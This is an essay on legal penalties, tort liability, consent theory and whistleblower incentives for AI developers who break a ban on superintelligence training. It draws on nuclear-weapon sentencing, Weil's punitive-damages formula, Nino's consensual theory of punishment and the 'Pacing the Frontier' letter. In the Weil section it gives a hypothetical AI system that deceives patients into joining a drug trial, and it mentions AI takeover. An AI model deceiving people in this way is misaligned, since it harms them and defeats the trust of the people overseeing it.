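In their summary, Sanders and Casar call the 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Common Dreams reports that Casar said it was the same penalty as for building a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* makes it illegal to knowingly take part in developing or making an atomic weapon. The same chapter sets a penalty of 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. The AI bill's maximum sentence of 20 years would be five years shorter than the minimum for building an atomic weapon.

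A 20-year maximum does appear elsewhere in the law on nuclear weapons. *18 U.S.C. § 832* sets it for anyone who willfully takes part in, or knowingly gives material support to, the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power". The term covers designated terrorist organisations and state sponsors of terrorism. This makes the sponsors' phrase "related to" defensible, but not Casar's version.

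Until December 2004, the maximum sentence for building a nuclear bomb was ten years, unless the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Congress then set a minimum of 25 years for the same conduct. This suggests that penalties for nuclear weapons reflect how frightened legislators were at the time and are a poor guide to what anyone deserves.

The comparison with atomic bombs can justify the AI bill's sentence only if the wrongs are also comparable. Someone who secretly builds an atomic bomb has built a device for killing a city, and the offence requires him to know what he is taking part in. According to Tom's Guide, the AI bill would require only recklessness, which is a lower degree of fault and therefore a reason for a lower penalty. A superintelligent system might kill more people than any bomb, which is a reason for a higher penalty, but people disagree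 about how likely that is.

The law on atomic bombs also has graduated penalties, which the AI bill lacks. The minimum sentence rises from 25 years for making the weapon to 30 for using it or threatening to use it, and the sentence is life if someone dies. These increases are small, since a judge can give life just for making the weapon, but a bomb-maker still has some reason to stop before he threatens anyone.

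Staff who supply parts for nuclear power plants are a better comparison for a careless engineer at an AI company, because they also work on something useful that could go disastrously wrong. The law that covers them has daily fines and shorter prison terms, and it applies only to knowing and wilful violations.

### Dissolving the company

The case for dissolving a company, the "corporate death penalty", is that fines may not deter rich companies and companies can't be imprisoned. A fine larger than a company's assets would destroy it anyway, and dissolution at least makes that outcome explicit.

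The best-known example of a corporate penalty harming innocent staff is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, after staff had shredded documents about Enron, and it collapsed. Most of its about 28,000 employees in the United States had never worked on Enron. In 2005, when little of the firm was left, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had told the jury too little about what state of mind the crime required.

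Punishment hurts innocent people as well as the guilty. When a judge sends a mother to prison, her children suffer, and nobody concludes that mothers should be immune. But judges consider the children, and they don't choose a sentence in order to hurt them. Dissolving a company is defensible on similar terms, if the company as a whole was seriously at fault and no milder penalty would stop it.

A penalty milder than dissolution would usually be enough to stop a company from repeating an offence. Tom's Guide reports that companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and assets connected with the violation, and that the new department could have dangerous systems disabled. A company that had lost its model, its chips and its licence to train another couldn't repeat the offence, but it could still pay its staff, debts and victims. Dissolution alone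 might do less for safety, since somebody would buy the computers and a competitor would hire the researchers.

Dissolving a company also creates the problem Stigler described. A board that has already broken the ban, and expects the company to be dissolved for it, loses nothing more by releasing the model. Legislators should save dissolution for companies that defy an order to stop or that lie to regulators as a matter of policy.

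### Charging for extinction in ordinary lawsuits

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk of extinction. No one can sue after an extinction, so ordinary compensation gives companies no reason to prevent one. But a dangerous system may cause smaller harms first, and Weil would let courts add the cost of the extinction risk to the damages in those cases.

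One of his examples is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives patients into taking part, and some of them get ill. The patients can sue. The case also shows that the system's aims were not what the company thought when it released the system, and the same fault in a more capable system could have killed everyone.

Each patient would receive a share of the whole uninsurable risk:

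punitive damages = N × (patient's loss ÷ all compensable losses) × (patient's elasticity ÷ average elasticity)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could compensate. The *elasticity* measures how closely the patient's injury is connected with the larger danger. If precautions that halved the patient's expected injury would also halve the risk of extinction, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.

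Suppose the system carried a one in a million chance of extinction, so that *N* is $82 billion on the earlier figures, and the company should have expected its compensable harms to total $1 billion. A deceived patient has lost $1 million, a thousandth of that total, so her basic share of *N* is $82 million. Deception is closely connected with the danger of losing control, so suppose her harm has an elasticity of 1 when the average is 0.5. Her share then doubles to $164 million. Someone else loses $1 million because the system misread a map. This is an ordinary mistake with an elasticity of 0.1, so that person's share is $16.4 million.

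The formula gives companies a good incentive to reduce the risk of extinction, because preventing ordinary injuries alone doesn't lower their total punitive damages. If a company halves the ordinary injuries but does nothing about extinction, each remaining victim's share doubles and the total stays at $82 billion. If it halves the risk of extinction, the total falls to $41 billion. The jury would also have to estimate *N* from what a reasonable person would have believed when the company trained or released the system.

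Weil's scheme works only if a dangerous system causes harm that leads to a lawsuit before it is strong enough to take over. The scheme also requires estimates of *N* and the elasticities, which Weil hopes tests of the models will eventually make possible. For now, a jury would have to choose between the company's expert, who would say one in a billion, and the patient's expert, who would say one in a hundred. Few companies could pay $82 billion, though compulsory insurance, which Weil also supports, would help.

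Supreme Court rulings are another obstacle. In 2003 the Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The deceived patient's punitive damages would be 164 times her compensation. In 2007 the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims in Weil's calculation are people outside the lawsuit who have not yet been injured.

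Weil would allow these damages even if no human was malicious or reckless, which is unusual for punitive damages. They are easier to defend as a charge for putting others at risk than as an expression of blame. But Weil's scheme is a poor model for fining the engineer, because a company can spread the charge over its customers and investors, while paying $164 million for a risk she couldn't control would ruin her.

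### Fines on firms today

Legislators have so far chosen much smaller numbers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the providers of general-purpose models. This is what each could cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue:

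| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% or 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million |

The company earns $1 million every 26 minutes. If a false safety report got a product to market a day earlier, the Californian fine would be worth paying even if the company were certain to be caught. The European maximum is much harder to ignore because it is 600 times larger and rises as the company grows.

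By Becker's formula, these fines are large enough only for very small risks of extinction. With a 50% chance of detection, a $1 million fine is right for an offence with an expected harm of $500,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is the expected harm from a chance of extinction of about six in a trillion. The European fine corresponds to a chance of about four in a billion. These laws mostly punish companies for failing to publish, report or cooperate, and a late report is not as serious as building a dangerous model. But lying about a dangerous model can be nearly as bad as building it, because the lie prevents anyone from stopping the project.

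The chief executive told such a lie. Under SB 53, his company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement about catastrophic risk, but he would face none himself. If he lied to a federal agency, however, he could already go to prison for up to five years under the general law against false statements, which Congress wrote without AI in mind.

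## Consent of those at risk and of those penalised

Two claims about consent need separate arguments. The first is that the foreign company wronged the farmer in Peru because he never agreed to let it risk his life. The second is that the state may punish the chief executive because he in a way agreed to the penalty when he went ahead with the training run, knowing that it carried a prison sentence. A worldwide vote in favour of the run wouldn't show that the engineer had agreed to go to prison for her part in it, and she can't consent to the risk for the farmer, whatever she signs.

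### Why nobody can ask everyone

A woman who drives to work slightly endangers every pedestrian on her route without asking any of them. If she needed everyone's permission, a single refusal would keep her at home, and the same would be true for anyone who wanted to fly a plane or light a gas stove. But if nobody ever needed permission, a company could expose a whole town to a high risk of death.

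The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed this puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, he asked how slight a probability of harm is enough to violate someone's rights. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, who surveyed the debate in 2012, call the puzzle the problem of paralysis.

*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible solutions to the paralysis problem. One is a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate anybody's rights. The other lets people impose risks as long as they compensate whoever gets hurt. The article finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless somebody can explain where the threshold lies.

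Risk thresholds for consent work badly for AI because the risks add up. Suppose the law let people expose others to a one in a million chance of death without their consent. A training run with a one in a million chance of causing human extinction would then be legal. A hundred companies could each legally do one such run, and together they would expose everyone to about a one in 10,000 chance of death.

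Compensation is more promising for ordinary risks. The philosopher Richard Endörfer thinks it can be a compromise for very useful activities that sometimes hurt people, since a ban would sacrifice too much and doing nothing would be unfair to the victims. Compulsory car insurance is one such compromise. But nobody can compensate the dead after an extinction. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. This principle counts heavily against risking extinction, but its defenders need to explain why it allows driving, since nobody can repair a death on the road either.

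Other philosophers ask whether a risk is justifiable to each person who bears it, whether or not she has agreed to it. Johann Frick defended a version of this approach in a 2015 article on social risk. He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a one in 1,000 chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if doctors choose the second vaccine, but Frick thinks this choice is permissible because it offers every child the better prospect.

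Applied to AI, this test gives different results for different people. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of killing everyone, but will produce excellent medicines if it doesn't. If the medicines would cut a cancer patient's chance of dying within ten years from 50% to 40%, the patient has good reason to accept the gamble. A healthy ten-year-old, whose chance would fall only from 1% to 0.8%, has good reason to refuse it. The numbers are invented, but any project with large benefits for the sick and a risk for everyone will divide people in this way. If the project has to be justifiable to *each* person, the child's objection is a serious problem.

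Frick judges a policy by people's prospects beforehand, while some contractualists judge it by what actually happens to the victims. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the second view is still viable, even though it seems to forbid many useful activities. Both views have to balance the claims of people at risk against those of the people who impose the risk, who also have rights, as Steigleder (2012) points out in *Risk and Rights*. Those rights are a good reason to let people drive, since a ban would ruin many lives, but a much weaker reason to let a company train one particular kind of model, since its staff could do other work.

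So the company doesn't need the farmer's signature, and not having it doesn't prove that anybody committed a crime. But the company can't defend itself by saying that he agreed.

### Votes, purchases and polls

A developer might say that the public has agreed indirectly. Congress could have banned superintelligence years ago and didn't.

Silence can count as consent, but only when everyone involved knows that it will be taken that way. Imbrisevic (2010), in *The Consent Solution to Punishment and the Explicit Denial Objection*, gives the example of a chairperson who says that she will end the meeting early unless anyone objects. If the other board members say nothing, they have agreed. But a suspect who stays silent when a police officer calls him guilty hasn't confessed. Nobody has told the public that its silence will count as accepting a risk of extinction, and many people have objected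 to that risk.

An actual vote would be much better. If Congress debated a training run's risks and then licensed it, Americans who disagreed would have had a say through their representatives. Democracies normally decide which risks to allow this way, although it isn't individual consent, because people who lose a vote haven't agreed to the risk. The developer could then fairly claim the public's authority.

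Purchases are weaker evidence of consent. Paying $20 a month for a chatbot shows that a customer finds it useful, but she may still think the industry is reckless, and she knows that cancelling wouldn't slow it down. People who never buy AI products face the same risk as customers.

A legislature should take notice if polls show that most voters want a ban. But a majority of survey respondents can't waive the rights of the minority, and answers often change with the wording of the question. The Future of Life Institute's open letter on superintelligence, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, calls for a prohibition to stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus on safety. Over 50,000 people had signed it when the newsletter came out. Public buy-in is a sensible aim, but the letter doesn't specify how to measure it or in which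 countries.

The farmer in Peru can't vote in American elections, so even a unanimous Congress wouldn't represent him. Australia and New Zealand made a similar complaint in 1973, when they took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court never decided whether the tests were legal, because France announced that it would stop them. A treaty would give the farmer some representation through his own government, although many governments represent their farmers badly.

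People who haven't been born can't consent, and neither can babies. We usually expect whoever decides for a baby to consider only what is good for the baby. A parent may agree to a risky operation that her child needs, but she may not enter him in a risky experiment for the sake of her shares in the hospital. Whoever decides on behalf of future people should meet a similar standard, so AI companies are a poor choice because they stand to profit from the risk.

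### Nino's argument that offenders consent

The argument that a participant has consented to the *penalty* owes most to the Argentinian legal philosopher Carlos Santiago Nino and his 1983 paper *A Consensual Theory of Punishment*. Nino starts from a problem with punishing people to protect society. When a government quarantines a healthy-looking traveller to stop a disease, she suffers for everyone else's benefit, but the government can make this fair by compensating her. It can't compensate prisoners for being in prison, because then the threat of prison wouldn't deter anyone. Punishment therefore seems to use some people for the good of others, and Nino thinks only their consent can make this fair.

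His argument goes like this:

1. If someone does something voluntarily, and knows that it necessarily has a certain legal consequence, she consents to that consequence. A passenger who takes a taxi consents to owing the fare, however much she hates paying.
2. One legal consequence of committing a crime is that the offender loses her legal immunity from punishment.
3. So someone who voluntarily commits a crime, knowing this, consents to losing that immunity.
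4. Her consent makes it fair to punish her, other things being equal, if the law is just, the authorities are legitimate, the punishment takes only things that she is able to give up, and it is a necessary and effective way to prevent a greater harm.

In Nino's theory, the offender consents when she commits the crime. She can consent without wanting to go to prison, just as a gambler who expects to win, or who plans to cheat, still owes the money if he loses. The theory doesn't depend on a social contract, in which citizens agree to the whole legal system.

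It follows that the team lead consented to the penalty when he read the test results and booked the computers anyway, and the chief executive consented when he approved the run. The team lead didn't consent to any penalty by taking a job at an AI company, even if he knew about the ban on his first day. The engineer had heard only rumours and probably never consented, because Nino says that believing a liability is possible, or even probable, isn't enough. She accepted a risk of breaking the law, which differs from accepting the penalty. For the same reason, Nino doubts that people consent to punishment for strict-liability offences they commit unknowingly.

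The theory can justify punishing a researcher who sincerely believes that superintelligence will save humanity, because she knew about the ban and the penalty and chose to go ahead. She is hard to blame, but Nino doesn't think that punishment requires blame.

One objection is that the offender can refuse to consent. Imbrisevic discusses an example from the philosopher David Boonin, in which a doctor at a roulette table puts his chips down to reach his pager and announces that he isn't placing a bet. Nobody would make him pay if the ball landed on the wrong colour. If the same reasoning applies to punishment, a chief executive could approve the training run and escape punishment by announcing that he does not consent to it.

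Imbrisevic replies that the doctor can opt out because betting is a shared practice in which everyone accepts that players may decline. Crime isn't such a practice, and a criminal who breaks society's rules can't consistently demand the benefit of a rule about opting out. He also argues that, on Nino's theory, the legal consequences of a crime are irrevocable.

This reply explains why the announcement has no legal effect, but it makes the offender's consent look much less like consent. If I can't do the act and refuse the penalty, it is odd to say that I agreed to the penalty. Nino has instead described a fair chance to avoid punishment. That chance is still important, and it is close to H. L. A. Hart's reason for punishing only people who have broken the law, but it can't show by itself that a penalty is fair.

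Nino's treatment of threats supports this reading. If a mugger threatens to shoot a woman unless she hands over her purse, and she refuses, she hasn't consented to being shot. Nino can say that the mugger, unlike a legislature, has no right to make the threat, and he does insist that the law must be just. But then the punishment is justified mostly by the justice of the law rather than by the offender's consent. Someone who thinks a ban on superintelligence is unjust won't change his mind on hearing that the offenders consented to prison.

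### Alexander's objection: death for parking offences

In *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander raises a more alarming problem. He imagines a satellite that detects every crime, reads the offender's state of mind, and instantly disintegrates anyone who broke the law knowingly and without excuse. Everyone has heard about the machine, and it disintegrates people who deliberately park for too long as well as murderers.

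Most people would call this a wildly excessive punishment for bad parking, but Alexander compares it with cases where we feel differently. In one, a burglar with a weak heart phones a homeowner to warn that hunting for hidden valuables might kill him. The homeowner hides them anyway, and the burglar dies. Few people think the homeowner had a duty to leave his valuables on the table. Alexander concludes that when the aim is prevention, even a disproportionate harm is permissible if the victim had no right to do what he did and had been warned. He accepts that a sheriff could put an automatic machine gun on the courthouse roof to clear sunbathers off the lawn, as long as he warned them first.

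Alexander (1986), in *Consent, punishment, and proportionality*, objected to Nino that if consent makes punishment fair, a person who knowingly overstays at a parking meter has consented to whatever penalty the law prescribes, including death. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knowingly trains a model one operation over the legal limit has consented to the prescribed penalty, whether it is a $50 fine or execution.

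In *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, Nino (1986) answers that the state should punish only to reduce harm overall, and that consent limits how it may do so but is not the aim. Executing people for bad parking does more harm than good, so the state mustn't do it, even if drivers have consented to it. He adds that some penalties, such as death, are wrong in themselves, and that a choice may not be voluntary when the person risks far more than she could gain. He also argues that punishment differs from the burglar's case because the burglar causes his own death, while judges and prison wardens choose to carry out a sentence.

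These are good answers for parking, but they are much less reassuring for AI because the harm the state wants to prevent is so large. Suppose that life imprisonment for a laboratory's entire staff of 1,000 were the only way to prevent a one in a million chance of extinction, which amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. The sentences would pass Nino's test of doing less harm than they prevent. Similar sentences for people who had done very little might pass it too. Nino accepts harsh penalties for petty offences when they produce a net benefit and his other conditions hold, and he thinks that intuitions to the contrary are prejudices based on bad examples.

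*La teoría consensual de la pena* (2021) argues that Nino's theory faces a dilemma. If social protection means only preventing harm, consent plays no part in justifying punishment. A broader idea of protection leaves more room for consent but has problems of its own. The better conclusion is that consent can't justify a harsher penalty than a person deserves. An engineer who knowingly goes slightly over the limit doesn't deserve to die, even if she was warned beforehand that the penalty was death.

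Hypothetical consent may also set some limit on how severe penalties can be. Finkelstein (2006) asks what penalties rational people would agree to if they were designing a system for themselves. She argues that they would value deterrence but reject the death penalty because of what they would lose if it were applied to them. AI researchers in the same position would probably accept fines and some prison terms, but not a doomsday machine.

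### Contracts for punishment

Consent is explicit in Robin Hanson's proposal. In *Who Vouches For You?*, he suggests requiring everyone to have an insurer who promises to pay the fine for any crime they commit. Clients could get cheaper cover by agreeing to prison, torture or exile if a court convicts them, or by accepting curfews, travel restrictions, ankle bracelets or an insurer who reads their emails. They could also join a group of friends who are all punished if any one of them is guilty. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* adds death to the list of punishments.

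The engineer would therefore know exactly what she had agreed to. Hanson even suggests a test to show that the client understands the contract, followed by a solemn signing ceremony. This is much closer to real consent than anything in Nino's theory.

Suppose the engineer's insurer offers her three policies. The first costs $150,000 a year and has no other conditions. The second costs $60,000 if the insurer may read her emails. The third costs $10,000 if she also accepts joint liability with her teammates and ten years in prison for breaking the ban. The chief executive would readily buy the first policy. Hanson notes that fines could vary with wealth, but rich people could still afford privacy much more easily.

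When an insurer reads the emails of someone who develops high-risk AI, her husband, her doctor and a journalist who writes to her about safety problems all lose some privacy without having agreed to it. She can agree to let the insurer monitor her work account, where her colleagues know about the monitoring, but she can't consent on behalf of everyone who writes to her personal account.

Joint liability is acceptable when only money is at stake. People co-sign loans for their friends, and everyone understands that a co-signer who pays hasn't done anything wrong. Prison is different because it condemns the person punished. If an engineer accepts joint liability and goes to prison because a teammate secretly started a banned training run, the state condemns her for something she didn't do, and her consent doesn't make her guilty of it.

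Some kinds of agreement are also invalid no matter who consents to them. John Stuart Mill thought that a person couldn't validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Torture raises a similar problem. A boxer who consents to being hit can still stop the fight, but a client who agreed to torture five years ago can't stop it when she changes her mind, and her earlier signature seems a terrible reason to continue. Nino's theory also rules out such an agreement if there are freedoms that people can't give up and freedom from torture is one of them, and it seems as strong a candidate as any.

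### When refusing is expensive

Signing an agreement is weak evidence of consent if the person had no reasonable alternative. Under Hanson's scheme, people without an insurer "must be punished severely", and he raises the possibility of treating them as outlaws, without the law's protection. Poor people with criminal records might have to work on isolated ships or in mining or logging camps to get insured, though he points out that some of them would be in prison today. One reader of his post objects that this assumes people have no prior right against being enslaved for failing to pay a premium.

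Under Nino's own theory, a choice can justify a burden only if the alternative carries no burden, or carries one that is fair for some other reason. If the engineer must either let an insurer read her emails or become an outlaw, her signature does not justify this burden unless someone first shows that it is fair to make everyone buy insurance and to treat the uninsured so harshly.

A scheme that covered only high-risk AI projects would be easier to defend, because an engineer who objected to it could take a job elsewhere and still live comfortably. Airline pilots accept alcohol tests that would be unreasonable for librarians, and it seems fair to tell someone who objects to the tests that she shouldn't fly planes.

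Leaving the job is harder for some people than for others. A researcher may have spent 15 years on a skill that no other industry wants, or her visa may depend on her employer. The law can help by requiring plenty of notice before new terms begin and by letting staff move to safer work. With those protections, monitoring at work and a moderate fine seem like reasonable conditions of a dangerous job. But those protections would still be a poor reason for imposing a cruel or wildly excessive penalty, because there are limits to what even someone who freely chose the job can consent to.

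### Why courts won't enforce penalty clauses

Contract law already puts limits of this sort on consent. Suppose a builder promises to finish a house by June and to pay the owner $500 for each day he is late. If each day of delay would cost her roughly $500 in hotel bills, a court will make him pay. If the contract sets the payment at $1 million a day, the court will normally refuse to enforce it, even if he read the clause carefully and signed it. She can still recover her actual losses.

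American courts generally enforce a sum fixed in advance only if it is reasonable in light of the loss the parties expected or the actual loss. British courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against Barry Beavis, who had overstayed in a free car park. The charge was much more than his overstaying cost anyone, but the Court thought the company had a legitimate interest in deterring people from occupying spaces for too long. A clause fails under the British test if its burden is out of all proportion to such an interest.

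One reason for the rule is that people who sign contracts expect to keep them, so they give little thought to what happens if they don't. Another is that a huge penalty gives the other side a reason to hope for a breach, or even to cause one. If her builder owed her a million dollars for delays, the owner would profit from them and might cause them herself, for example by withholding the keys. Courts also think that contracts should compensate people, and that punishment is a job for the state, which has to prove guilt and answer to voters.

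In 1985 the judge Richard Posner applied the rule but doubted that it made sense for experienced businesses, since a company might offer to pay a penalty to show that it will keep its word. An AI company could have the same motive. If it promised to pay its rivals $10 billion if it trained a banned model, they would have more reason to trust it than if it only published a pledge, but a court might not enforce the promise. A legislature could make an exception for such agreements, ideally with a limit on the amount.

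Nino compared punishment with contracts, relying on the fact that the law enforces unequal bargains when both sides have consented. But the law doesn't enforce wildly excessive contractual penalties, so the comparison supports a limit on punishment as well as a role for consent.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Some AI company staff have asked for rules that would bind them. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed.

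An open letter from employees of frontier AI labs, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, warns that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

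It might look hypocritical to ask for a brake while pressing the accelerator. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the better explanation. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose a signer scores the possible outcomes for her own laboratory like this, where higher numbers are better:

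| | Other labs slow down | Other labs race |
|---|---|---|
| Her lab slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Her lab races | 4 | 1 |
| Her lab races and faces an expected penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, her laboratory does better by racing, getting 4 rather than 3 if the others slow down and 1 rather than 0 if they race. The others reason in the same way, so everyone races and she gets 1. With an expected penalty of 2 for racing, her laboratory does better by slowing down, getting 3 rather than 2 if the others slow down and 0 rather than −1 if they race. Everyone then slows down, so she gets 3 and nobody is penalised.

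Any expected penalty above 1 would work. A signer could therefore sensibly vote for a rule that would punish her own company, and keep working there until the rule passed. In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling noticed the same pattern among ice hockey players, many of whom played without helmets but would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

The table also shows why she might reject a rule that applied only in America. If Chinese laboratories kept racing, the rule would leave her worse off, moving her from 1 to 0. Someone can therefore consistently want an international slowdown and oppose a purely national one.

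It would be unfair to treat signing the letter as consent to 20 years in prison, because the letter doesn't mention fines or prison and doesn't ask for a slowdown now. Signers also disagree about what they want. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

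Most of their colleagues haven't signed. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count in which the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, or about 4% overall. The table may show that the other 96% would benefit from a rule with penalties, at least if they rank the outcomes the same way. But as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, a contract that somebody would have signed doesn't bind her as a real one does. So a legislature that wants to bind the whole industry has to justify the rule by the danger to the public.

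A signer of the letter who later broke an international rule of the kind she had asked for could hardly complain that the restriction was unfair, since she would be taking advantage of everyone who obeyed it. She could still object that the penalty was too large, or that nobody had told her the model was over the limit.

Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, is also on the list. Endorsing the bill comes closer to accepting a penalty than signing the letter does. If the bill became law and he broke it, his endorsement would be good evidence that he knew about the law, but a judge would still have to decide how long a sentence his conduct deserved.

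## Paying staff to report, refuse or leave

The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" still earn their living by building frontier models. A government or an employer could instead pay them to report a banned training run, refuse to work on it, or resign.

Rewards need a better defence than the fact that nobody goes to prison and anyone can turn them down, because people can turn down bribes too. Those two features do make rewards look much easier to justify than penalties.

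### Four ways to pay for safety

An award for information pays someone for reporting a violation. Most of the moral objections are to this kind of payment, because it rewards an employee for getting her colleagues into trouble.

Safety-linked pay depends on how safe the work turns out to be, like the team lead's extra money for passing an outside review. In 2024 Microsoft began basing part of its senior executives' pay on the company's security. But safety is hard to measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company still called 2010 its best year for safety and gave its executives safety bonuses, because its overall injury rate was low. After a public outcry, the executives donated the money to the victims' families. An AI company that paid bonuses for few incidents could make the same mistake,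 since a year with few incidents is weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Some companies already claw back pay. After Wells Fargo's staff opened huge numbers of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the bank recovered or cancelled more than $130 million of two executives' pay. American rules also require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on faulty financial statements, even if the executives did nothing wrong. That seems fair, because the company paid for profits that didn't exist. An AI company could likewise recover an engineer's bonus for releasing a safe model if the model turned out to be dangerous. It couldn't fairly recover her salary, because she did the work she was paid for. She will probably have spent the bonus by then, so it is more practical to hold back part of it for a few years.

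Money can also make it easier to resign. A fund could pay a year's salary to anyone who leaves a frontier laboratory over safety. The accounting scholars Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, workers made more complaints about workplace safety, presumably because they were less afraid of losing their jobs. But a resignation fund would also pay people who were leaving anyway, and it might cause a laboratory to lose its most careful staff. George, the chemist who works slowly on weapons, would do more good by staying.

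Paying people to refuse is harder to arrange than paying them to report or leave. If an engineer gets $50,000 for refusing to disable a safety check, her colleagues have a reason to invent dangerous requests so they can refuse them. It is simpler to give her a legal right to refuse while keeping her ordinary salary.

### How the SEC pays informants

The best-known award programme belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices American financial markets. Suppose the chief executive told investors, as well as the regulator, that the company was building no such model. That could be securities fraud, and the engineer could report it. Under the rules in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), her claim would go like this:

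1. She gives the SEC original information voluntarily, before it asks her for any.
2. The SEC investigates and its own lawyers bring the case. She doesn't sue anyone, unlike people who bring suits in the government's name.
3. If her information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, she can apply for an award.
4. The SEC awards 10% to 30% of the money it collects, which she shares with any other successful informants.

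If the SEC won $50 million from the company and collected $40 million, the whistleblower's award would be between $4 million and $12 million. If the SEC collected nothing, the whistleblower would get nothing. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award for someone who had saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it hadn't collected any money.

When the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless the informant behaved badly or gave little help. In other cases, it pays more to informants who provided important information, helped investigators or used the company's own reporting system, and less to those who delayed unreasonably or took part in the wrongdoing. The money comes from a fund financed by sanctions on violators, so neither taxpayers nor defrauded investors pay for the award directly.

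The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The year before, it made 48 awards worth about $60 million. Most informants fare worse than these totals suggest. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counted $88 million in awards by early August, of which nearly 90% went to three people. Fourteen others got less than $500,000 each. The SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

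The SEC received about 26,000 tips in the same year, or 400 for every award. The $158 million works out to about $6,000 a tip. This figure is crude, since awards come years after the tips that earn them, and two people sent about 12,000 of the previous year's 27,000 tips. An engineer with copies of the test results would have a much better chance than the average informant, but she would be unwise to resign expecting an award that makes her rich.

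Awards to informants may soon shrink, because they are a share of the sanctions and so depend on the agency's willingness to impose them. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the total money the SEC obtained in its cases at $1.095 billion, down from $17.9 billion a year earlier.

### Does money bring employees forward?

The most influential study is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, and the SEC only 7%.

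Federal law lets private persons sue over fraud against the government and keep part of what they recover. Healthcare employees have a better chance of such a reward than most, because their companies sell a lot to government programmes. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Part of that difference could come from something else about healthcare, such as nurses and billing clerks finding it easier to see fraud. The researchers found no sign that the money had produced more frivolous suits.

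They also found that in 82% of cases where employees gave their names, the employees said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had seen their jobs change significantly for the worse. So it is surprising that anyone reports fraud without an award, and an award has to be large to leave most informants better off.

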